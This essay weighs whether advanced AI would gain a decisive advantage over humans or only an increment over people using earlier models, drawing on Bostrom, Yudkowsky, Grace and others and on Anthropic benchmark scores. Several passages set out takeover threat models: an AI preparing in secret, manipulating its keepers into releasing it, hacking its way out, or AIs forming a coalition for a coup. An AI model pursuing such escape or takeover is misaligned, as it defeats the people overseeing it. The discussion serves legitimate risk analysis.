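# Does Advanced AI Gain a Decisive Advantage over Humans, or Only an Increment over Earlier Machines?

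## Two ways to measure an AI system's advantage

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rest on the claim that an AI system, or whoever controls it, would become so much more capable than everyone else that nobody could stop it. How plausible this is depends partly on the tools everyone else has. One can compare a new system with people who have no AI (the unaided comparison) or with people who already use earlier AI systems (the aided comparison). An *aided human* is a person or organisation using the best machines available to it. Critics of the catastrophe arguments argue that the right comparison is with aided humans, and that each new system adds only an increment to what they can already do.

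The dispute predates today's chatbots. It came up in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that gave the catastrophe argument its best-known form. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant imagined an AI and a human competing to devise trading strategies. Another replied that a more realistic rival would be a human working with a narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task. Grace later took up the point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where she called human-level capability a moving target.

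### One coding model, two comparisons

Programming offers unusually clear measurements of how AI compares with an unaided person, and the AI's advantage looks overwhelming. Each time the AI developer Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make this code four times as fast. Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, makes it about 70 times as fast on average. A training run that originally took an hour would take 15 minutes with the researcher's code and 52 seconds with the model's.

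The new model's lead is much smaller if the researcher can use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier. Anthropic reports no score for a researcher and a model working together on this test, but the pair can do at least as well as the model alone, because the researcher can simply accept the model's code. Mythos Preview alone brings the hour down to 69 seconds, so the new model's lead shrinks from about fourteen minutes to at most twenty seconds. Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, scored very slightly lower than Mythos 5, so it would have no lead over a researcher using Mythos 5.

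The scores below come from *When AI builds itself* and from Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 5. A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests, published at release. The last column is calculated by division.

| Who rewrote the code | Date | Average speed-up | What is left of a one-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled researcher without AI, 4–8 hours of work | – | 4× | 15 min |
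| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3× | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 3 min 38 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× | 1 min 46 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9× | 69 s |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 69.6× | 52 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 68.5× | 53 s |

The gap is modest only when the aided researcher has a recent model. Opus 4 was thirteen months old when Mythos 5 appeared, and it did slightly worse on this test than a person working alone. Judging by these scores, a researcher whose best model was that old was hardly better off than one with no model at all.

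The test may also understate the step from one model to the next. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs. Once a model has removed most of the inefficiency, a better model has little left to remove. Anthropic therefore added a harder version of the test, which starts from code that is already fast. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 tied on the easy version, but on the hard one Opus 5 reached 14.2× and Mythos 5 reached 8.4×.

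Other measures of neighbouring models also show small differences, but they have their own weaknesses. On the website Arena, users choose between two anonymous answers, and their votes are turned into a rating. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 1766 points for front-end programming and the older GPT-6 Astra had 1764, well inside the margin of error. The rating measures what users like, and they may not notice a gain in ability that their requests do not call for. On FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Claude Opus 5.5, about seven weeks older, scored 62.3%, according to Anthropic's own figures in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The gain is under eight percentage points, or a fifth of what Opus 5.5 was missing from a full score.

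A small improvement can still matter a lot to users if it makes a model's work reliable. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that before Opus 4.5 he had to correct Anthropic's coding program so often that it did not clearly speed him up. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right, and using the program became faster than doing the work himself.

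Meanwhile, programmers who work without AI are getting hard to find. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This has made it harder for the research organisation METR (2026) to measure how much AI helps. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025, and that August it began a larger experiment with newer tools. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and some withheld the work they expected AI to speed up. In a February 2026 progress report, METR concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but it no longer trusts this kind of trial to show by how much.

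The choice of comparison also shapes the figures that companies quote. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI models. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. An employee who lost access to Mythos Preview, however, would have fallen back on Opus 4.6 rather than working without AI. When Opus 5 arrived, Anthropic found no coinciding jump in its internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research.

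### Generations, tools and agents

In this report, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at the time, and a *generation* is a new frontier model or family of models that clearly outperforms the one before it. A new version number therefore doesn't always mean a new generation. Generations are currently short. Willison counts three major jumps in the ability of coding models within twelve months. The lead also moves between companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model ability.

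People can use a model as a tool or as an agent. *Tool AI* performs a bounded task on request and pursues no goal beyond that task. An early chatbot that wrote a few lines of code for an engineer to copy into a file was tool AI. An *agent* chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. Anthropic says its engineers moved from chatbots to coding agents that edit whole files, and then to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The distinction matters for the aided comparison because the aided human may have only tools while the new system acts as an agent. People disagree about whether a person with good tools can keep up with an agent of similar ability.

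It also matters whether people can keep the machines they have. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. Most frontier models are closed, and people use them through a service run by the developer or a partner. Users can't download any of the eight releases from November 2026 that TecAdmin lists. Access to a closed model can end abruptly. Willison recounts that the US government placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model in the same way once copies are in circulation.

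*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers call a short takeoff fast or hard and a long one slow or soft, though they disagree about where to draw the line. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution lasted about a century, even a soft takeoff would last only one to ten years.

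### Decisive strategic advantage

The "DSA" in Kokotajlo's title stands for *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for the extreme case of relative power. In the wording Kokotajlo quotes, the holder has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Kokotajlo notes that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use this ability, or might try and fail through bad luck.

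The ability to dominate the world also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone do so in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This is the aided comparison applied to a whole civilisation. The same page adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, so showing that no AI system could dominate the world would not rule out that one could destroy it.

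Authors do not always make clear who would hold the advantage. There are three main candidates, and the aided comparison works differently for each.

The holder of the advantage might be a single AI system acting for itself. Its opponents would then include its developer and every other AI system that people still control.

The holder of the advantage might instead be a company or state that owns the system. Such a holder consists of humans aided by AI, so its advantage depends on the difference between its machines and those of its rivals. The holder's size also matters. In the 2014 reading group, Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world, but she added that any small group within the project would have found this hard. Kokotajlo reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly accepted that a major power might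 pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a corporation could. Kokotajlo answers that a corporation would not need to fight its government, because it could take the government over from within through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

Finally, AI systems might hold the advantage collectively, even if no single one could dominate anybody. Kokotajlo imagines powerful systems forming a coalition and launching something like a coup. The aided comparison counts older machines as assets of the people who use them, but if those machines joined the coalition, their users would lose that aid when they needed it.

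### Outperforming people and overpowering them

People in this debate often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that AI outperforms people at tasks, that it outperforms aided humans, and that it can overpower everyone else.

AI now clearly outperforms people at some tasks, and Anthropic's code test is one of many examples. But this does not mean it can do their jobs. Opus 5 beats the highest human scores on all but two of the automated research tasks in Anthropic's suite, yet Anthropic judges, after using the model extensively, that it is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

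Showing that AI outperforms aided humans requires a comparison with people using their machines, which neither of Anthropic's system cards includes for the code test. The aided humans may still lose. A participant in the 2014 reading group cited a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by Rybka, an older chess program rated at about 3050, played Stockfish 5, then the strongest program, rated 3290. Stockfish won by 3.5 points to 0.5. Four games are a small sample, and a human partner can contribute less in chess than in most work, but the match shows that help from an older program does not guarantee a close contest.

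The claim that AI can overpower everyone else goes much further. Beating Naroditsky gave Stockfish no power over him. Power over people also comes from money, allies, legal rights, trust and physical force, and Grace doubts that an advantage in intelligence would outweigh all of these. The AI would also face governments, armies and companies with machines of their own. But a system would not have to be better at everything to overpower people. A narrow lead might be enough if it came in the right field and lasted long enough to use.

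Three positions have grown up around these claims.

- **Decisive advantage.** Bostrom compares humanity's future to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and expects a machine superintelligence to stand in that relation to us, most clearly after a fast takeoff.
- **The predecessor argument.** A new AI system has to compete with earlier machines and the people who use them, and on this view, which Grace has put forward as a serious possibility, its advantage over them is small.
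- **Small steps, decisive result.** Kokotajlo has argued, with growing reservations about his own reasoning, that one faction could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff, without any sudden leap.

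## The case that advanced AI gains a decisive advantage

Writers made this case long before any machine came near human ability. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed the mechanism that most later versions of the argument use.

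*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

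Good's definition compares the machine with a person working without a computer, but he also considered people who had one. Until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, with the computer calculating and the person supplying the imagination. He also expected this stage to end abruptly. He thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. People might then have human-level machines for only a very short time before much better ones appeared.

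In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error in the world, while people adapt thousands of times faster because they can test ideas in their heads. He concluded that a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals.

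Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also didn't think anyone could keep it locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. While the captors spent one minute on a request, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next one. Strict built-in rules might make a machine safe, but Vinge expected them to make it less able too, so competition would favour machines without them.

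### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Vinge distinguished a mind that is only faster from one that is better. He suggested that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a similar distinction and adds a third form of superintelligence.

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, Bostrom estimates, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
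- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Companies and scientific communities are weak examples.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

Bostrom thinks any one of these could eventually build the other two, but they pose different problems for people relying on older machines. More hardware might make up for a lack of speed or numbers. More copies of the old system may not help, though, if the new one has ideas the old one could never have.

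### How fast the system improves

Bostrom describes the pace of an intelligence explosion with a simple relation:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter. Some comes from the system's developers, and some comes from the rest of the world through published research and better chips. The system supplies more as it becomes able to do the work. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further gain requires. It rises when the easy improvements run out and falls when somebody finds an easier method.

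Suppose 100 researchers are improving an AI system, and each point of ability takes ten researcher-years. They gain ten points a year. Later, when the easy improvements are gone, a point takes 20 researcher-years, so the same team would gain only five. But if the system can now do the work of another 300 researchers, the gain is 20 points a year, double the original rate even though each point takes twice as much work. Each further point also makes the system a better researcher, so its contribution keeps growing. Bostrom calls the stage at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement the *crossover*. The system in this example has passed it, because it does three-quarters of the research.

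Bostrom also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. The system might be able to spread onto far more hardware than its developers had been using, or to read a vast amount of text it had not yet seen. Only one key insight might be missing. The gap between a dull person and Einstein, which looks enormous to us, may also be small on the full scale of intelligence.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay posted to the EA Forum, objects that these arguments assume the speed they are supposed to prove. A short stretch of the scale could still take decades to cross, and developers with a promising system would already be using all the hardware they could get. One reader replied that a shorter distance should at least tend to take less time. The argument from unread text has weakened most since then, because developers trained the language models of the 2020s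 on much of the public internet while those models were still well below human level at most work. That leaves no comparable store of text for later models. The rest of Bostrom's case does not depend on this argument, because optimization power could still rise steeply.

### Why the leader would pull away

The same arithmetic shows why Bostrom expects the leading project to outrun the second. When the team above needs 20 researcher-years to gain a point, a rival with the same number of researchers needs only ten, because it can learn from the leader's work. If people do all the research, the rival gains ten points a year to the leader's five and catches up. But if the leader's system adds the work of 300 researchers and the rival's weaker system adds the work of 20, the leader gains 20 points a year and the rival 12. The rival still needs only half as much work per point, but the leader's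 stronger system more than makes up for that.

Bostrom gives an example in which two projects are six months apart. Each takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach an intelligence far beyond humanity's combined ability. The leader reaches that level three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and could use those months to shut the rival down. If the same process took decades, Bostrom would expect several projects to go through it at the same time, so this part of his case depends on a fairly quick takeoff.

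In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) thinks that even a week's lead could grow into a large technological gap before the runner-up could close it, if the leader's gains compound quickly enough. He expects an AI to look for improvements that pay off quickly, such as better code, before it waits for new chip factories. An investment that returns a tenth of a percent an hour, reinvested every hour, grows more than six thousandfold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same year.

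### One project against the world

The main objection to this account is that a single project is tiny compared with the rest of the world. Companies get most of what makes them more productive from outside, and a project that relied only on its own output would lose all of that. In the 2014 reading group, Grace used Google as an example. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time. A project could drive its own growth only if its products did a large part of its work. To outgrow everyone else, it would also need to supply itself with inputs that rival the whole world's, and Bostrom gives no figures to show that a project could do this.

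According to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson holds a similar view, that AI would improve mainly through the work of the whole economy and no single system would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the improvement. The two debated it online in 2008.

Yudkowsky replies by asking why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%. He attributes this to knowledge crossing borders, which lets countries that are behind easily import what others have discovered. The improvements in our ancestors' brains did not spread to chimpanzees, which fell further behind. On this view, a project doesn't have to produce as much as the world does. It can start from everything the world has published, but it then has to keep its own gains private and reinvest them faster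 than others can rediscover them.

Yudkowsky lists conditions that would favour a runaway by a single project, including a small number of leading projects, a good deal of secrecy, and designs so different that one project's improvements are useless to another. He thinks large enough returns on self-improvement would let one project win even without these conditions. In 2013 he conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster through sharing, which made it easier for him to imagine a world of many competing AIs. The frontier in 2026 only partly meets his conditions. Few companies are at the front and most keep their models closed, but the lead has moved between them.

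Yudkowsky doubts that people would fare much better if Hanson were right. AI systems could trade improvements with each other but could not install them in human brains, which have "no USB ports". He compares people in such a world to a poor country whose laws keep foreign investment out. Even without a single dominant AI, humans might have little say in a world run by many AI systems.

### What the leader could do with its lead

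To explain how a lead in intelligence could become power, Bostrom lists six tasks at which a system might excel. He calls very great ability at any of them a *cognitive superpower*.

| Superpower | What the system could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself smarter and so acquire the abilities it lacks |
| Strategizing | Plan for distant goals and outwit opponents |
| Social manipulation | Win supporters or persuade its keepers to release it |
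| Hacking | Escape, steal money and take over computers |
| Technology research | Develop weapons and means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy hardware, services and influence |

Intelligence amplification matters most in Bostrom's account, because a system can use it to gain other abilities. In his takeover scenario the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it is strong enough to win.

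*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that the preparation would take years. New technology requires experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make a chemical reaction or a clinical trial finish sooner. The AI would also need factories, energy and raw materials, as well as permits and lawyers until it was strong enough to defy governments.

In the comments, a defender of the fast scenario cited Yudkowsky's idea that an AI could work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a laboratory, and get back proteins that assemble into a machine that can build other machines. The defender thought such machines could double in number every 100 seconds, extract uranium from the sea and produce a million nuclear missiles within hours or days. Another commenter calculated that extracting the uranium would take more water than the Mediterranean holds. That figure is ten times too high, but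 the corrected one is still about half the Mediterranean. The defender accepted the point about uranium and suggested engineered viruses instead, adding that a superintelligence might think of something better. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any plan shown to fail can be replaced by an unknown one.

A slower version of the argument avoids most of these problems because it allows a few years to build factories and run experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in that time. If one side got most of that progress, its advantage could still be decisive.

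### Chimpanzees and humans

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas and Vinge's with rabbits both rest on an actual case in which a difference in intelligence decided who controls the planet. Yudkowsky develops the argument in the most detail. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he thinks most of the remaining difference lies in how they work. Evolution made these changes blindly, and he sees no sign that each improvement took much longer than the one before. Yet the changes allowed humans, unlike chimpanzees, to reach the Moon. If a modest change in the brain made so much difference, a further change in the same direction might leave us as far behind as chimpanzees are now.

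This assumes that the gap comes mainly from better brains. But humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned, and nobody invents a rocket without relying on other people's work. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that the more of the gap numbers and writing explain, the less the individual brain explains. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold once, when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and machines have no similar jump left to make.

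Yudkowsky answers that the two causes work together, because chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans are near the limit of what shared knowledge can do, since people pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy them whole. A critic can reply that the first small step in sharing knowledge may have brought most of the benefit. Yudkowsky responds with the example of the printing press, which came long after speech and writing and still seems to have changed a great deal. He admits that historical growth records can hardly settle the question.

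If shared knowledge explains most of the gap, the analogy is weaker for today's AI. Chimpanzees could not read what humans wrote, but people can read and use much of what AI systems produce, and the systems themselves learn from human writing. The analogy becomes strong again only if AI systems begin to accumulate knowledge that people cannot absorb or use. It also leaves out the help people could get from earlier AI systems. To include that help, the analogy would have to give the chimpanzee *Homo erectus* as an ally.

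### Why older machines might not save their users

Yudkowsky stresses that human groups scale badly compared with software. Training a human expert takes decades, while a trained AI system can run on new hardware as soon as someone copies it. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. AI systems in the team's position could have copied the strongest player's skill to every member. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and says this substantially weakens the evidence.

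Computers can also perform far more steps in sequence than people can. If humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 can carry out a hundred times as many steps in a day. Each step is much simpler than a remark, though, and Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

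Like earlier machines, advanced AI can be copied and can work faster than people. Anyone with access to last year's model can run many copies of it, and it need not be slower than its successor. Copying and speed therefore give the newer system an advantage over people who use older machines only if those people hold the machines back, for example by having to read and approve what they do. Otherwise, the newer system gains a decisive advantage only if it is better in some other way and the gap opens too fast for people to respond.

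Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of a fast-growing gap with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance and raised the reaction in small steps. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when self-improvement will take off, though he does not claim that AI will behave like uranium. If the new system changed faster than the weeks or months governments need to react, people might still have their older machines but not know what to ask them to do.

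Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than design them, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. They say a superintelligence with its own goals would win a conflict with humanity, even though nobody can say exactly how, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves. They also compare humanity to Aztec soldiers meeting Spanish guns for the first time. This comparison assumes a large gap, since Aztecs who already owned slightly older guns would have known what they were facing.

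Soares and Yudkowsky do not expect earlier AI systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. In their view, a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to do this, and nobody could trust one strong enough to do it. Developers can experiment only on systems that cannot yet overpower them, but their method has to work the first time on a system that can, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again. This problem is more serious if the first such system is far ahead of the last one people could control, because tests on the older system would then reveal little about it. If the lead is small, the older system is nearly a match for the newer one.

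## The case that each generation competes with its predecessors

One can accept that AI will far outdo unaided people at almost everything and still doubt that it will gain a decisive advantage. On this view, a powerful new system arrives in a world already full of powerful machines, most of which work for people. The argument has at least four versions, which differ on which machines matter, so evidence against one may not weaken another.

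### A general AI among specialised machines

The earliest of the four versions comes from Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for the idea of smart contracts. Around the beginning of 2011, he argued on his blog, Unenumerated, that a general AI, able to do any intellectual work, would compete poorly with specialised software. People had been giving machines intellectual tasks for centuries, starting with arithmetic and going on to accounting and typesetting, and each machine did only its own job. Szabo expected this to continue until specialised software did nearly all the world's intellectual work and people spent their time entertaining and looking after one another. A general AI that appeared then would face quadrillions of specialised programs, each better than it at some task. Szabo thought it would lose to them "whether in the market or in war".

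Part of his case was economic. Dividing labour makes an economy far more productive, and he saw no reason why machines should be different. He also argued from the theory of computation, using the example of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general learner. Roughly, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could do this. Even a time-limited version needs time that grows exponentially with the size of what it is trying to understand.

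The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, from about a billion at 30 bits to about a billion billion at 60 bits. A specialised method avoids searching through most of them because its designer already knows something about the problem. If the designer knows that the data lie close to a straight line, the computer only has to find the line's slope and height.

Szabo also thought that learning machines would improve quickly only where people could simulate the world accurately. The computer scientist John Koza had spent about 20 years using simulated evolution to produce designs. By Szabo's count, Koza had produced about 20 useful inventions this way, largely in electronics, where simulations are good. Szabo therefore expected improvement to be gradual, not runaway, and faster in some fields than in others.

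In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that a general AI wouldn't have to beat the specialised machines, because it could use them. People are inefficient generalists too. They understand little of what goes on inside their computers and often learn to use a program by running it and seeing whether the result looks right. A general AI could do the same, and Gwern asked why it shouldn't eventually do it better than people. Until then, it would only have to earn enough to pay for its hardware.

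Szabo answered that people are not generalists in this sense. Their genes give them many special-purpose abilities, and parents, schools and jobs add more. People learn most of what they know from others and discover very little of it from raw data. When Gwern suggested that a general AI might earn money by solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, Szabo replied that a program built for CAPTCHAs would do it much better.

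Szabo's forecast has done badly so far. General models arrived long before specialised software had taken over nearly all intellectual work, and they have done well in the market. The models that programmers adopted in 2025 and 2026 also translate, summarise reports and answer legal questions, and customers often buy one model for all these jobs. Szabo was right that learning from nothing is hopelessly slow, but developers train language models on a vast record of what human specialists have written. This is much the same shortcut that he said people take.

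Specialised software is still useful. Stockfish is better at chess than a chatbot, and a calculator is cheaper and more reliable for arithmetic. But a coding agent can run compilers, tests and search programs itself, much as Gwern suggested. One could defend Szabo by calling a language model a bundle of specialised skills, as he did with people. His forecast would then hold, but only because any successful system would count as specialised.

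Szabo's broader point, that a new machine has to compete with machines already at work, does not depend on those machines being specialised. In 2026 a new model's closest competitors are mostly other general models, including its own predecessor. Szabo also assumed that people would keep owning and controlling their machines.

### Human level as a moving target

Grace argues that if people keep getting a tool version of each new ability, an AI agent may never gain an overwhelming lead over them at important tasks, though she allows that it might. Her argument does not depend on a forecast of which kind of machine will win. She uses art as an example. By 2022 anyone could use an AI image generator to make a picture in seconds. An agent built then to make art by itself would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using a generator. People had become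 far faster at making pictures in those seven years, with no change in their brains.

The person's tool doesn't have to be older than the agent. Both might use the same underlying model and differ only in who decides what to do next. Grace still sees some advantages for the agent. Developers might be unable to train a system to a certain level without producing an agent, so that no equivalent tool exists. An agent can also take the final goal into account at every step. If a publisher asks an image generator for a book cover, the generator may lack information that an agent running the whole sales campaign would have, such as that most buyers will see the cover as a thumbnail on a phone. Grace adds that people use their own minds more smoothly than they use tools.

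She argues that a smaller gap puts less pressure on people to hand over their work, so they would lose control more slowly and could do more about it. Governments might, for example, subsidise human involvement or put AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. She does not claim that aided people would win.

Grace also questions how much power a clever individual has. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice might need a day to fetch some water, while Bob can order drinks from another continent. Bob owes this to what earlier people discovered and to the huge number of people he can trade with. An AI twice as clever as any person would draw on the same stock of technology as everyone else, and would not get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years,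 even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

Grace mentions an exception in a footnote. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but no number of them working together can solve a ten. The first AI to solve a ten would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it would have overtaken all of humanity. Last year's model might not help, because if one copy can't get past nine, a thousand copies may not either.

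Grace expects moderately superhuman systems to add to shared knowledge. Most households sell their labour and buy what they need rather than develop private technology, and she thinks the work of AI systems will mostly be sold in the same way, with the proceeds going to the systems' owners. Yudkowsky's runaway project instead keeps its discoveries private and reinvests them. Who is right depends partly on whether a developer gains more by selling its best model or by keeping it for its own use.

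In a brief reply to Grace on Twitter, Soares accepted that narrow systems without strong goals could exist but thought they "won't matter". He also wrote that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins from genetic instructions, show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". Presumably he meant that cells already build whatever they have instructions for, so anyone who understood proteins well enough could make extraordinary things without building a factory first. Yudkowsky's scenario of a DNA sequence emailed to a laboratory relies on the same idea.

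If that is right, a cleverer system might gain great power from understanding alone. But biologists also have AI systems that predict how proteins fold. To gain a decisive advantage over people with slightly older tools, the new system would have to design something those people could neither design nor defend against.

Grace had also argued that the usual case for catastrophe would apply to corporations, which pursue goals of their own and do things no individual could. Soares answered that combining people can't make a corporation superintelligent. This is a good reason to doubt that numbers alone would make up for a lack of ability, but the humans Grace describes also have machines to help them.

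A reader of Grace's essay objected more simply that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together are better than a person working with an AI, and the person becomes a "third wheel". This may be true, but it doesn't establish how large the AI pair's advantage would be, which is the subject of Grace's claim.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, expect developers to keep building more capable systems after the first superhuman ones, so their case does not depend on how far those first systems surpass people. Competition makes the tasks harder. Suppose one political party has an AI that places adverts well enough to win an election. Once the other party has one too, winning takes a stronger system. They argue that some system will eventually be able to disempower humanity.

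A commenter objected that the level of ability needed to take over the world also rises over time. Some future system could take over the world of 2022, but it would face a later world, in which people had learned more about controlling AI and had other AI systems to help them. The commenter compared this to soldiers and their weapons. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with only 168 soldiers, and a much smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. Yet no modern soldier can take over even a small city alone, because other soldiers have modern weapons too, and anyone planning a coup has to persuade many of them to join.

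One author conceded that the original reply had not dealt with this point well, but still expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. People might also lose control without an open takeover. They could still own the economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from it.

### Long-term strategy and short-term tools

Later in 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, separated the two sides by how far ahead an AI system's goals reach. A short-term system produces something that others can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A long-term system pursues a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out, perhaps over years. Taking over the world is a long-term goal. The short-term category is much wider than tool AI, because it includes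 systems that drive cars or trade shares.

Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant competition is between long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive supported by AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. If both have equally good engineers, the second firm's advantage can come only from having a better chief executive. They expect this advantage to be small, mainly because they think the distant future is too unpredictable for greater intelligence to help much.

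Barak and Edelman also compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand the reason and check whether the market share rises. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which is right only because there is a good answer to every possible sequence of replies. Nobody could explain briefly why the strategy should work, and the company would benefit only if it followed the plan to the end. They doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI that far.

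They argue that AI could escape human control in the way people fear only if two conditions hold. First, somebody has to build a powerful AI with long-term goals. Second, AI must need long-term goals to be powerful in several important fields, because otherwise people could keep up by using short-term systems. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the second for several reasons.

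People may be able to take useful parts out of a long-term system and put them into a tool. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Some of its components inspired improvements to Stockfish, which then overtook programs trained the way AlphaZero was. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, so people might be able to follow and judge a plan they could never have thought of. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took generations of scientists to discover.

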